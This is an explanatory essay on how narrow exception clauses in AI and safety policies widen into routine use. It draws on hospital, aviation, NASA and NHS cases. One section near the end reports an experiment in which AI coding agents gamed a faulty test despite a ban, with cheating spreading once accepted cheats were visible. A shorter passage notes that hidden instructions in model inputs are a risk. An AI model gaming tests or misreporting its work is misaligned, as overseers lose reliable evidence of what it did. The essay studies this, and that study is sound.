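# How narrow exceptions in AI deployment policies widen into routine use

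## What an exception clause is and how it can widen

An exception clause is the part of a rule that lets someone depart from it under stated conditions. Policies on artificial intelligence (AI) contain many such clauses. For example, a hospital may require a radiologist to read every scan but allow software to report a scan alone when the hospital cannot reach a radiologist. The base rule is the ordinary requirement, here that a radiologist reads every scan. The trigger is the condition that permits a departure, and each departure is an invocation. The exception rate is the number of invocations divided by the number of all occasions on which the base rule applied.

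Rules need exceptions, because a rule without any will eventually forbid something sensible. But a clause meant for rare cases can come to cover ordinary ones, sometimes without any change to its wording, so nobody can tell from the text alone how much an exception covers.

### Waivers, exemptions and overrides

A waiver is an exception that a named authority grants for a particular case or system. In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued a memorandum, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, that requires US federal agencies to test, assess and monitor "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on rights or safety. An agency's chief AI officer may waive one or more of these requirements for a specific application.

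An exemption is a standing exception that covers a whole category without anyone having to request it. *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act (European Commission edition) contains one. Before anyone acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition, two competent people must separately confirm it. This requirement does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

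An override is an exception that the person at the controls decides to use on the spot. For example, the US Code of Federal Regulations' *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* allows a pilot to deviate from any of the general operating rules in an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, but only as far as the emergency requires.

Real texts use these words loosely. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) notes in *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* that agencies use "waiver" and "exemption" in various ways. ACUS itself uses them to draw a different distinction, based on whether Congress authorized the departure expressly or by implication. The OMB memorandum calls pilot programs "exempt" from its minimum practices, but only if they are small, short and certified by the chief AI officer, which makes the arrangement look more like a waiver. An auditor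 can ignore the label and ask who, apart from the user, had to agree beforehand.

### The five parts of a clause

An exception clause should specify five things: the trigger, who may invoke it, the scope (how much of the base rule it lifts, and for which cases), the duration and what record is kept. A complete clause can be short. The South Dakota Legislature's *Administration of facility pharmacy* (2015) takes only a few sentences to cover a health facility whose pharmacist is away. The table compares it with the federal waiver and the pilot's override.

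| Part | Federal AI waiver (OMB) | South Dakota pharmacy rule | Pilot's override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Compliance would raise overall risk to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations | The pharmacist is not available | An in-flight emergency requiring immediate action |
| Who may invoke it | The chief AI officer, who may not delegate the decision | A designated registered nurse, or a physician, physician assistant or nurse practitioner | The pilot in command |
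| Scope | One or more requirements, for one application or component | Prepackaged drugs or a single dose, enough for immediate needs | Any rule in the same part of the regulations, as far as the emergency requires |
| Duration | Until revoked, with yearly certification | Not stated | The emergency |
| Record | Written determination, report to OMB within 30 days, public summary | A record by the person who takes the drugs | A written report, if the regulator asks for one |

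Each of these clauses is loose in at least one part. The pharmacy rule has no test for "not available", so it is unclear whether a pharmacist asleep at home with a phone by the bed would count. Its narrow scope makes up for much of that, because a nurse who reads the trigger generously still gets only enough for immediate needs. The federal waiver's trigger leaves a great deal to judgment, since someone has to decide what an "unacceptable" impediment is, but one accountable officer and a public record provide some restraint. The waiver is weakest on duration. OMB requires the officer to certify each waiver every year, but a missed certification does not automatically end the waiver. The yearly certification is therefore not quite an expiry date, which would end the exception unless someone renewed it.

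The pilot's override has the loosest wording of all. It probably works as well as it does because in-flight emergencies are rare and the pilot is aboard the aircraft. Anyone copying its wording into an AI policy should check whether similar conditions apply there.

### Emergencies and absent staff

Rules on AI often allow exceptions "only in an emergency" or "only when no human is available". These conditions sound similar but fail in different ways.

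An emergency trigger depends on a judgment about events. The EU's AI Act normally requires a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before a high-risk system goes into use. According to the European Commission's *Recital 130*, police and civil protection authorities may in duly justified situations put a specific high-risk system into service without prior authorization, provided they request it during or after the use without undue delay. The US directive on autonomous weapons also allows a waiver for urgent military need. People can reasonably disagree about whether a situation is urgent enough, and the person deciding often wants to use the tool. Such a clause therefore depends heavily on after-the-fact review, in which someone else checks, soon after the clause is invoked, whether the trigger was met.

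"No human available" looks more objective, because a phone log can show whether a radiologist picked up. But this condition depends largely on staffing, and the organization that benefits from the exception usually also sets the staff schedule. It can meet the condition by leaving a post empty, without anyone misreporting who was available on a given night.

A chronic shortage of radiologists makes this worse. *From Pilot to National Infrastructure*, published by the radiology-AI vendor Harrison.ai, reports that in 2024 no UK radiology department could meet its reporting requirements within contracted hours. The vendor has an obvious interest in showing a shortage, and the figure concerns workload rather than on-call cover. But if it is roughly right, the condition "no radiologist is available" could be met on an ordinary working day unless the clause defines availability narrowly.

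### A hospital as a worked example

The numerical example that follows uses an invented hospital, but software that reports some scans without a radiologist does exist. In *UKIO 2025 reflections* (2025), the vendor Oxipit describes its product for autonomously reporting chest X-rays that the software classes as normal with high confidence. The product carries the European CE mark, though Oxipit says UK rules do not permit this use unless certain conditions are met.

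The hospital takes 2,000 chest X-rays a month outside normal hours. Its base rule requires a radiologist to read every scan before the report goes out. Its exception clause lets the AI release a report alone only when staff can reach neither of two on-call radiologists within 60 minutes. Each radiologist is unreachable 10% of the time, independently of the other, so both are unreachable 1% of the time (0.10 × 0.10), and about 20 scans a month should qualify.

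The estimate of 20 invocations a month assumes that the two radiologists are unreachable independently, but a major accident or a failed phone system would make both unreachable at once. If *p* is the chance that each is unreachable and *r* is the correlation between the two absences, the chance that both are unreachable is *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*). With *p* at 10% and a modest correlation of 0.3, that is 3.7%, or 74 scans a month. With perfect correlation, it is 10%, or 200 scans. A hospital that expected 20 invocations and finds 74 may have made a bad estimate rather than overused the clause, which is a reason to measure how often both radiologists are unreachable before the clause takes effect.

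The clause has a trigger and a scope (one report at a time). It does not specify who declares the radiologists unreachable, what that person must record, or when the permission expires.

### More use, looser reading, new text

Widening is the growth of an exception, and it takes three forms.

The simplest way for an exception to widen is for it to be used more often while its wording stays the same. Suppose one of the hospital's radiologists leaves and nobody fills the on-call post. The exception now applies whenever the remaining radiologist is unreachable, which is 10% of the time, so the AI releases 200 reports a month alone. That is ten times the original number, all of them within the rule. Smaller changes can also have a large effect. If both posts stay filled but each radiologist becomes unreachable 20% of the time, the exception rate rises to 4%, because doubling each radiologist's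 absences quadruples the time when both are unreachable.

Looser reading means people apply the same words to cases they would once have excluded. At the hospital, staff might begin to count a radiologist who answers but is busy as "unreachable", or give up after one unanswered call instead of trying for an hour. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses the term "normalization of deviance" for when a whole group comes to accept as normal what its own standards once ruled out.

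An aviation case shows how easily a limit can stretch, even among careful people. Garmin's Emergency Autoland can fly and land an aircraft without help from anyone aboard. The flight manual supplement for the King Air B200 restricts the system to "emergencies resulting from pilot incapacitation", as The Air Current reported. On December 20, 2025, a King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado, and the system switched itself on. It was the first activation in service, and neither of the two pilots was incapacitated, according to AINonline's *King Air B200 Lands After Garmin Autoland Activation* (2025). They put on their oxygen masks and chose to leave the system engaged, and it landed the plane safely near Denver.

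The operator cited the pilot's authority to deviate from any rule in an emergency; it did not argue that its pilots had been incapacitated. So a broad override in one text loosened a narrow limit in another, and a person checking only the flight manual would not have foreseen it. The Air Current explains that the narrow limit had allowed Garmin to certify Autoland to lower reliability standards than airliner systems must meet, because the safety case assumed a crew that could no longer fly. That reasoning does not fit a flight with two able pilots aboard, though their decision may well have been right. This is one event and not a trend, but Garmin has said it is learning from it, and the US aviation regulator opened an investigation.

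Amendment is the most visible form of widening because it changes the text. The AI Act of 2024 let providers of high-risk systems "exceptionally" process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analyzes the original provision, Article 10(5). In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026) moved the provision to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of other AI systems and models. The safeguards carried over: other data must be inadequate for the purpose, access must stay under strict control, and the organization must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

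The legislature explained publicly that deployers as well as providers can cause bias, and that systems outside the high-risk class can too, such as some scoring tools for public permits. That is a respectable argument, and widening by amendment is often just a legislature or a board changing its mind in public. Even so, the word "exceptionally" now covers far more organizations than it did in 2024.

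Even a tiny amendment can widen an exception, and a committee might mistake it for a stylistic edit. If the hospital's clause changed from "can reach neither radiologist" to "cannot reach both radiologists", a single absence would arguably be enough. The chance that at least one is unreachable is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%, so on that reading the exception would cover 380 scans a month instead of 20.

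### Real need, function creep and relabeling

An exception can be invoked more often without widening. If an outbreak of pneumonia doubles the hospital's out-of-hours scans to 4,000 and the radiologists are as easy to reach as before, the AI will release about 40 reports on its own. That is twice as many as before, but the exception rate is still 1%.

However, the rate alone is not always enough to judge whether an exception has widened. The same outbreak might keep both radiologists off work for two weeks, and the rate would climb through nobody's choice. An unfilled post can produce the same rise. The two cases differ in whether the cause was outside the organization's control and whether use falls back once the cause has passed. Some cases will remain arguable, such as that of a hospital that advertises a post for a year and finds no one.

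Function creep differs from widening because it is a change in kind. *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does. If the hospital began using its X-ray software to decide which patients to send home, that would be function creep. If the software released 200 reports on its own instead of 20, that would be widening, because it would still be doing the job the hospital bought it for. The Autoland flight and the EU amendment are also widening by this test, because the aircraft system was still landing a plane and the sensitive data still serve to detect bias. Counting how often an exception is invoked will not catch function creep, since a new use need not involve the exception at all.

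A count of waivers can also miss tools that agencies reclassify so that the rule no longer covers them. In April 2026, when the deadline for the federal AI requirements passed, FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that waivers were hardly in use. The Department of Energy was one of the only agencies with one. But the department had also moved two deployed AI tools from "high-impact" to "not high-impact", and the Environmental Protection Agency had done the same with a records management system. The minimum practices then stopped applying to these tools without a waiver. The decisions may have been correct, and an office assistant doesn't obviously threaten anyone's rights.

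Suppose the hospital relabels 500 of its 2,000 monthly reports as "preliminary notes", which the base rule does not cover, and lets the AI send them out without anyone reading them. The exception clause now applies to the other 1,500 reports, of which about 15 qualify for the exception. The exception rate is still 1%, but the AI now handles 515 of the 2,000 reports alone, or roughly 26%. An audit of the clause therefore has to count the reports removed from the base rule as well as the uses of the exception.

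## How an exception becomes routine

Counting invocations can show an auditor that use of an exception has grown, but not why. The right remedy depends on the cause. An expiry date will not fix a shortage of radiologists, and hiring more of them will not help if staff have stopped worrying about unread scans. Accident researchers, psychologists and legal scholars have offered explanations, but the quality of their evidence varies greatly.

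### Nothing went wrong last time

Vaughan drew the idea of normalization of deviance from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart soon after launch in January 1986 when hot gas escaped through a joint in a booster rocket. Engineers had known for years that gas was damaging the rubber seals in these joints, although the design allowed for no such damage. In 1985 NASA placed a launch constraint on the joint, which should stop any launch until someone resolves the problem or formally waives the constraint. A manager then waived it for one flight after another, including Challenger's last. In Vaughan's account, the people involved were mostly following the rules. When they judged a certain amount of damage acceptable and the shuttle returned safely, that amount became the baseline for judging the next flight.

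NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in February 2003, after foam insulation from the fuel tank hit the wing during launch. Debris had struck shuttles for years without causing a disaster. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) said the organizational causes included "reliance on past success" in place of sound engineering, such as tests to find out why a part was not performing as required. An independent team had given NASA much the same warning after a 1999 review. According to Government Executive's *What Went Wrong* (2003), the board examined the role of normalization of deviance in both accidents.

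A shuttle that returns with a damaged seal shows that a shuttle can survive that much damage once. It also shows that the seal does not work as designed, but people with a launch schedule to meet may forget that more easily.

Even a run of flights with no damage would have been weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If each use carries a risk *q* of harm, the chance of *n* uses without harm is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Challenger's last flight followed 24 shuttle flights without a loss. If the risk of losing a shuttle had been as high as 10% per flight, there would still have been an 8% chance of 24 flights without a loss.

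The invented hospital from the previous section faces the same problem. Suppose its AI misses something serious in one of every 200 reports that it releases alone. At 20 invocations a month, there is a 90% chance of no serious misses in the first month and a 30% chance of none in the first year. After a period without misses, staff could easily conclude that the software is safe and relax the clause. If use then rose to 200 invocations a month, they should expect about 12 serious misses a year. It is also doubtful that anyone would notice a miss when no radiologist has looked at the scan.

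Waivers also piled up at NASA. *NASA Cuts Down on Space Shuttle Safety Waivers* (Kelly, 2005) reports that Columbia flew with 1,672 waivers for flaws in critical systems, twice as many as Challenger. The program had nearly 6,000 waivers of all kinds, which a two-year review after the Columbia accident cut to about 500. These totals need careful interpretation because thousands of the discarded waivers concerned parts that no longer flew, systems that engineers had since redesigned, or procedures that no longer mattered. Some were duplicates, and one type of problem could generate hundreds of separate waivers. A member of the Columbia board also told TIME that many waivers were legitimate and that every launch would have some.

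Not all 6,000 waivers represented current dangers, but the clutter was itself a hazard because managers could no longer see which risks they were accepting. Most of the waivers on file in 2003 dated back to a purge after the Challenger accident, and Kelly reports that NASA often granted waivers that were never removed. The criteria for granting them were also loose. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board quotes a 1988 review that called NASA's waiver decisions for critical items "subjective" and found the supporting arguments biased toward proving the design safe.

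The security researcher Johann Rehberger sees the same habit in companies that deploy language models. As Willison (2025) summarizes the argument, companies let a model's output trigger consequential actions, this usually goes well, and they gradually stop having people check. This is an observation, and Rehberger does not count how often it happens. It applies especially where attackers can hide instructions in text that the model reads, because a year without incidents may mean only that nobody has tried an attack.

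### Cost and workload

An exception usually saves somebody time, so people have a reason to use it even when they know the danger. The safety scientist Jens Rasmussen built a general model around this in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He describes work as a space with three boundaries, which are financial failure, the most work that staff will accept, and the boundary of acceptable performance, past which errors and accidents happen. Managers push away from financial failure, and workers look for ways to save effort. People also keep trying small variations in how they do the job, which Rasmussen compares to the random motion of gas molecules. Because both pressures push the same way, these variations add up to a steady migration toward the boundary of acceptable performance.

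At the hospital, the pressure would be to shorten the hour that staff must wait before they let the AI release a report. Suppose a radiologist who has not yet answered is equally likely to answer in any given minute, and 10% of the time is still silent after an hour. If the two radiologists answer independently, the number of scans a month for which neither responds within *t* minutes is 2,000 × 0.01^(*t*/60). A 60-minute wait leads to 20 uses of the exception a month, as before. The number rises to 63 with a 45-minute wait, 200 with 30 minutes, and 632 with 15 minutes. Each 15-minute cut roughly triples the use of the exception, though it may seem harmless on a busy night.

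Overlapping safeguards can hide the change. If several defenses protect against the same accident, breaching one has no visible effect, and Rasmussen expects all of them to decay when cost pressure dominates. One of his examples is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge, Belgium, in 1987. Different people handled the ship's design, the harbor, cargo, passengers, the timetable and the crew. All of them had been trying to save money or time, and none could see the combined effect. Similarly, the hospital's night staff might use the exception freely because a radiologist rereads the scans in the morning, while the radiology department drops that reread because the AI supposedly works alone only in rare cases.

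NASA was under cost pressure. Warwick reports in FlightGlobal that the shuttle's budget and workforce shrank by 40% in the 1990s. Board member Stephen Turcotte objected that the program "should not be deciding its own margins".

A related idea is "practical drift", from Scott Snook's study of the 1994 accident in which US fighter jets shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. In Snook's account, separate units gradually replaced the written procedures with local habits that suited their daily work. The mismatch became dangerous when the units suddenly had to rely on each other to follow the original plan. Two departments can similarly develop different but sensible interpretations of what triggers an exception clause.

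Rasmussen drew on field studies and investigations of disasters such as Bhopal and Chernobyl. *Risk management in a dynamic society* does not measure how many ordinary workplaces drift, or how quickly. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift. The simulation shows that the forces he names could cause it, but not that they do so in any particular hospital.

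If the model is right, some obvious remedies will help less than expected. Rasmussen expects people to use up any extra safety margin, and thinks that safety campaigns work only while someone keeps up the pressure. If a hospital adds a third on-call radiologist, the other two might answer their phones less promptly. Rasmussen recommends making the boundary of safe operation visible and giving people practice at working near it.

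### When real emergencies become rare

People applying an emergency clause have to decide whether a case belongs to a category, and their idea of the category can shift even without pressure from cost. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed this with colored dots in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. In the first experiment, 21 Harvard students each looked at 1,000 dots, one at a time, and decided whether each dot was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue, and during the first 200 trials half came from the blue side of the range. That share then stayed the same for some students, while for the others it fell in steps to 40%, 28% and 16%, and then to 6% from trial 351 onward.

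Students who saw a steady mix judged the dots the same way at the end as at the beginning. Those who saw fewer and fewer blue dots began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not.

The effect persisted even when the researchers warned participants that blue dots would become rarer, and when they asked them to be consistent. Offering $10 to the five most consistent people seems to have reduced but not eliminated it. A sudden drop in blue dots had about the same effect as a gradual one. When blue dots became more common instead, participants became stricter about what counted as blue.

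Levari and colleagues then tested judgments closer to real work. Participants viewed a series of 800 computer-generated faces, and as threatening faces became rare, they began to judge neutral faces as threatening. In the experiment closest to policy, participants played members of a research ethics board and judged 240 proposals. Once clearly unethical proposals became rare, participants rejected more of the ambiguous ones.

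A duty officer who handles requests under an "urgent need" clause might change in the same way. If true emergencies become less frequent, the most pressing ordinary requests may start to look like emergencies. Use of the clause would then fall more slowly than the number of emergencies, even if everyone acted in good faith.

But the shift could also narrow an exception. If flagrant misuse becomes rare, the people who review invocations may begin to object to ones they would once have passed, just as participants on the mock ethics board did with ambiguous proposals.

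There are two other reasons to be cautious about this result. The participants judged hundreds of items in a single sitting, whereas staff may invoke a clause only a few times a year. Other research also suggests the opposite effect. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) note that in a substantial body of work, mostly on visual search, people miss more targets when targets are rare, because they become more reluctant to call an ambiguous item a target. An officer affected this way would overlook real emergencies rather than imagine extra ones.

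Researchers have not settled when each effect applies. Albrecht and Spektor (2025) still ask in the subtitle of *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change* whether the 2018 effect is universal or depends on context. The open-science group FORRT hosts a call for collaborators on a new replication, *Prevalence-induced concept change*. For now, category stretching is a plausible explanation for widening exceptions where staff sort many cases every day, but a weak one elsewhere.

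### One accepted breach

Someone who wants to use an exception in a doubtful case will often look for an earlier doubtful case that was allowed. The law professor Eugene Volokh analyzes how this can go wrong. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) defines a slippery slope as any situation in which a decision you might like materially raises the probability that other people will later make one you oppose. The later decision need not follow logically from the earlier one.

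An exception can become routine when people remember the permission and forget its limits. Volokh's example is *Smith v. Maryland*, in which the US Supreme Court let the government obtain, without a warrant, a list of the numbers a person had dialed. The court gave several reasons, including that callers knew the phone company kept such records. More than twenty years later, people cited the case in a debate about tracking Internet use without discussing that reason, which did not apply there. Staff at the hospital could likewise remember letting the AI report alone but forget that they did so while both radiologists had the flu.

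Small steps also attract little opposition. Few people will spend a committee meeting arguing over 15 minutes of waiting time, and those who do risk looking petty. A first step may make the next one cheaper, too. Volokh argues that gun registration could make confiscation more attractive because the government would know where to look. Once a hospital has paid to connect its AI to the records system for rare cases, using it for ordinary ones costs almost nothing extra.

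Volokh thinks people can accept a rule that has a rare exception or two, particularly if the exceptions share a compelling justification such as an emergency. But as exceptions accumulate, some people eventually conclude that the exceptions have become the rule. He bases this argument on examples from legislatures, courts and public opinion. He thinks it may also apply to administrative decisions but does not examine them closely.

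An experiment on AI agents, rather than people, now provides evidence of how an accepted breach spreads. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which every correct solution failed one faulty test. The instructions forbade agents to tailor their code to the tests. Agents could honestly submit correct code that failed, or stop and report the problem, or they could cheat by writing code to produce the wrong answer that the faulty test required.

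When agents worked alone in Vaid's experiment, only 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of earlier submissions. Of the agents that saw a teammate's dishonest submission marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest submissions.

Approval strongly affected whether agents cheated. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68% did so when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Even with no cheat to copy, adding one sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests raised cheating from 4 of 68 agents to 30 of 68. The sentence described how the system worked, but many agents apparently took it as permission.

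Catching cheats did not fully prevent more cheating. Vaid had an AI reviewer check submissions, and it rejected all but one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents who then saw those cheats in the record, 59 cheated. They may have learned a method from the record even where it showed that the cheat had been rejected. Warnings from an honest teammate were much less effective after approval. Among warned agents, 20% cheated when the cheat carried no label, compared with 82% when the system had already accepted it. If people behave at all similarly, objecting to a doubtful use of an exception is far more effective before the first approval than after it.

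That condition is very uncertain, because Vaid's agents broke an explicit ban rather than stretching a legitimate exception. All the tasks involved programming, most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model, and Vaid usually planted the first cheat. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied an accepted cheat.

The habit also carried over less when a fresh agent took over with only the previous agent's notes. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of those that had not. After a handoff, the figures were 39% and 32%. The results are still directly relevant to companies whose agents ask a person for permission before risky steps, if other agents can read the approvals.

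### The trouble with learning from accidents

Challenger, Columbia, Zeebrugge and the Black Hawk shootdown all involved drift, but researchers studied them because people died. Researchers rarely study an exception that an organization used for a while and then retired without harm. Accident cases therefore cannot show how often exceptions widen, or how dangerous it is when they do.

The table gives two imaginary worlds, each with 1,000 exception clauses and ten accidents.

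| | Widening is common and harmless | Widening is rare and dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Clauses that widened | 900 | 100 |
| Accidents among them | 9 (1%) | 9 (9%) |
| Clauses that did not widen | 100 | 900 |
| Accidents among them | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.1%) |

In both worlds, investigators who read only the accident files would find that the clause had widened in nine cases out of ten. To tell the worlds apart, they would have to look at the 990 clauses that never led to an accident.

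Hindsight makes the bias worse. Rasmussen observes that workers practically never follow rules to the letter, so after an accident an investigator can easily find someone who broke a rule by following established practice. Studies of nuclear power plants repeatedly found that operators modified their instructions, often for good reasons given their workload and the time available. Civil servants can bring an office to a halt by following every rule. An auditor who treats each new reading of a trigger as decay would therefore condemn a lot of good work.

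An absence of known harm is useful evidence only if someone looked for harm in a way that could have found it. The hospital learns very little from merely receiving no complaints about the AI's solo reports. If its radiologists reread a random 600 of those reports and find no serious miss, the true rate of serious misses is probably below 0.5% (the 95% upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number checked). That result may be a good reason to relax the base rule openly.

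Claims about slippery slopes need the same discipline. A committee can't check a claim that a clause "will be abused", and Volokh thinks slippery slope arguments have earned their bad reputation by being too abstract. He asks people who make them to name the mechanism and explain plausibly what the steps would be. Otherwise a committee may reject a beneficial exception only because some members fear what others will do with it later. *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, another analysis of these arguments, likewise stresses that a first step can make the next more likely without making it inevitable.

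### Evidence from ordinary exceptions

Naming the mechanism also makes it testable, because each one should leave different traces in an organization's records.

| Mechanism | What the records should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Success without harm | Use rises after quiet periods and drops after a known error | Use does not change after an error |
| Cost and workload | Use follows workload and staffing, and waiting times shrink | Use keeps climbing after staffing recovers |
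| Stretching of the category | Invocations hold steady while the cases become milder | Cases are as serious as they were at the start |
| Precedent | Use jumps after one doubtful approval and spreads among people who know of it | People who never heard of the approval change just as much |

For a fair test, researchers would list exception clauses when organizations adopt them, before anyone knows how they will turn out, and follow all of them for several years, including those that organizations quietly drop. In 2003, Volokh similarly called for case studies of situations where a slippery slope seemed plausible but no slippage occurred.

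Someone would also have to judge whether each invocation met the original trigger. Levari and colleagues found that people's standards can shift as they work through a series of cases, so the judges should see early and late invocations in random order, without dates. In Vaid's study, the language models that confirmed the cheats similarly received submissions in shuffled order, with no indication of which experimental condition each came from.

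A sample of 100 clauses would be enough to show whether exceptions widen often or rarely, since about 90 would widen in one of the imaginary worlds above and about 10 in the other. Measuring the harm would take a much larger study. If widening doubled the share of clauses that lead to an accident from 1% to 2%, researchers would need about 2,300 widened clauses and as many that had not widened to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would do better to measure something more frequent than accidents, such as errors that a second reader finds in a random sample of cases. They should also check cases handled under the base rule, since radiologists miss things too, and measure the exception's benefits, such as how much sooner patients got their results.

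To separate the mechanisms, researchers would need variation that the staff did not choose. A hospital group could introduce a new expiry date or a stricter waiting time at randomly chosen sites first and compare them with the other sites. Staffing changes made for unrelated reasons would also help separate cost pressure from the other mechanisms.

Waivers from the US government's AI requirements could be a good place to start. So few were in use in April 2026 that researchers could follow nearly all of them from the beginning, if they also tracked the tools that agencies relabel.

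## Checking hospital clauses on emergencies and absent staff

Hospitals wrote exceptions for emergencies and absent staff long before they bought AI. For a few of these exceptions, there are counts of how often staff used them, which avoid the bias of accident reports.

### Emergency access to patient records

Most electronic record systems let staff open a record they would not normally see by declaring that they need it. Hospitals call this override "breaking the glass", after the cover on a fire alarm. Rostad defends the idea in the thesis *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems*, arguing that care is too unpredictable for strict rules and that getting the information matters more than privacy in a crisis.

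Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined access logs from a hospital that relied heavily on such overrides. They concluded that staff used the overrides too often, and in too many parts of the hospital, for them to count as exceptions. A later review, *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice*, cites a Norwegian study of access control in which about 45% of users authorized themselves to open patient records, and about half of 100,000 records were opened this way. These figures are second-hand, and logs from around 2006 are a poor guide to the rate in hospitals today.

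If nearly half of all users use break-the-glass access, the ordinary permissions probably did not fit the work, and a few nosy employees cannot be the main explanation. Norwegian hospitals mostly granted access by role, and a role tied to one ward does not cover a patient who moves to another. An auditor who finds this should examine the ordinary permissions before blaming the staff.

Heavy use also makes it impractical to review every access afterward. If a reviewer needs five minutes to decide whether one access was justified, checking 50,000 would take about 4,200 hours, or more than two years of full-time work. A random sample of 500 would take about a week and give a good estimate of how often staff lacked a reason, which would help show whether use of the exception was widening. But the sample would have only a 1% chance of including the one access in which an employee looked up a neighbor.

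### Medicine cabinets and the Vanderbilt death

Many hospitals keep ward medicines in computer-controlled cabinets. Normally a clinician enters an order, a pharmacist checks it, and the cabinet releases the drug to the nurse. If a patient cannot wait, an override releases the drug before the order is entered and checked.

A 2025 review of research on these cabinets, *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*, found that many studies had looked at unnecessarily frequent overrides. Most of the reasons were mundane, such as queues at the cabinet, nurses' uncertainty about which overrides the hospital permitted, and written procedures that did not match what it allowed in practice. Suggested remedies include having doctors enter orders promptly, so that fewer nurses reach the cabinet before the order does, and making nurses select a clinical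 reason for each override. The hospital could also use those reasons to decide what to fix.

The best argument against treating every override as misconduct is that people will find a way around a safeguard that does not fit their work. A stricter rule may just push them toward a workaround that leaves no record.

The best-known override took place on December 26, 2017, at Vanderbilt University's hospital in Nashville, Tennessee. A 75-year-old patient recovering from bleeding around the brain asked for something to help with anxiety about a scan. A doctor ordered the sedative Versed at 2:47 p.m., and the pharmacy verified the order at 2:49. When the nurse looked up the patient at the drug cabinet, the order did not appear. At 2:59 the nurse used the override and mistakenly took out vecuronium, a drug that paralyzes the muscles, and the patient died.

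The nurse used the override because the order was missing from the screen, not because a pharmacist was absent. The pharmacy had finished its check ten minutes earlier. The clause was also too broad, since it allowed the release of a paralyzing drug that nobody had ordered for this patient. The South Dakota pharmacy rule is narrower, but even it would not necessarily exclude a dangerous drug.

It is harder to establish how common overrides had become at Vanderbilt. The hospital's medication safety officer testified that it had had some technical problems with its cabinets, which could have made overrides more frequent. According to the Institute for Safe Medication Practices' *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*, this type of error could happen anywhere, given weaknesses that are common in hospitals. Neither statement gives the number of overrides or shows that a cabinet fault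 caused this one.

By 2021, Vanderbilt University Medical Center had a written rule limiting overrides to urgent cases or direct oversight by a licensed practitioner. Anxiety before a scan would hardly count as urgent. The center also tracked the volume of overrides, but listed the benchmark as "undefined, keep as low as possible". Volume alone doesn't show the exception rate, and without a benchmark, no number of overrides requires anyone to act.

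A jury convicted the nurse in March 2022 of gross neglect of an impaired adult and negligent homicide, but acquitted on the more serious charge of reckless homicide, according to the newsletter Patient Safety Solutions. Reviewing an exception after its use depends on staff being candid about why they used it, and a prosecution may make some of them less candid.

### Corridor care in England

A shortage can also meet the condition for an exception every day for years. In England's National Health Service (NHS), the rule is that patients receive care in a space designed, equipped and staffed for it. When a hospital is full, staff look after some patients in corridors, waiting rooms or storerooms, which is known as corridor care. This is a useful precedent for AI clauses that begin "only when no human is available", because they also depend on a shortage.

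NHS England's *Principles for providing patient care in corridors* (2025) allows corridor care only "in extremis and for the shortest possible duration". Yet NHS England concedes in the same guidance that some hospitals use corridors more regularly and that "this use is no longer in extremis". It had already conceded this in September 2024, in its *Principles for providing safe and good quality care in temporary escalation spaces*.

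The rules on which patients may be treated in a corridor became more detailed. The 2024 guidance excluded children. The emergency medicine blog St Emlyn's counted at least ten excluded patient types in the December 2025 version, including severely frail people. These exclusions may well protect those patients, but they don't increase the number of beds.

England had no national count of corridor care until May 2026, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Secretary sets plan for NHS to eradicate corridor care* (2026). The count covers episodes of at least 45 minutes. In May, more than 2,200 patients a day, or about three in every 100, received corridor care in emergency departments, according to Public Finance's *‘Deeply concerning’ data reveals corridor care affects three in 100 patients* (2026). Morning Star's *More than 3,000 people a day treated in corridors in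 June* (2026) put the June figure at 2,432 a day, with another 749 on other wards. By October, the emergency department figure had reached 2,718 a day.

The number of exceptions rose by around a fifth in five months, none of them in winter. Some of the rise comes from higher demand, since the department also reports record summer attendances, so the exception rate may have risen less than the count.

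The Royal College of Nursing, the nurses' union and professional body, also reported heavy use of corridor care, with nearly 100,000 instances in September (*Corridor care entrenched as NHS heads towards winter, says RCN*, 2026). In December, it warned in *One million on corridors by end of year as practice spreads* (2026) that the practice was moving beyond emergency departments. The college campaigns to end corridor care, but its September figure is in line with the official ones.

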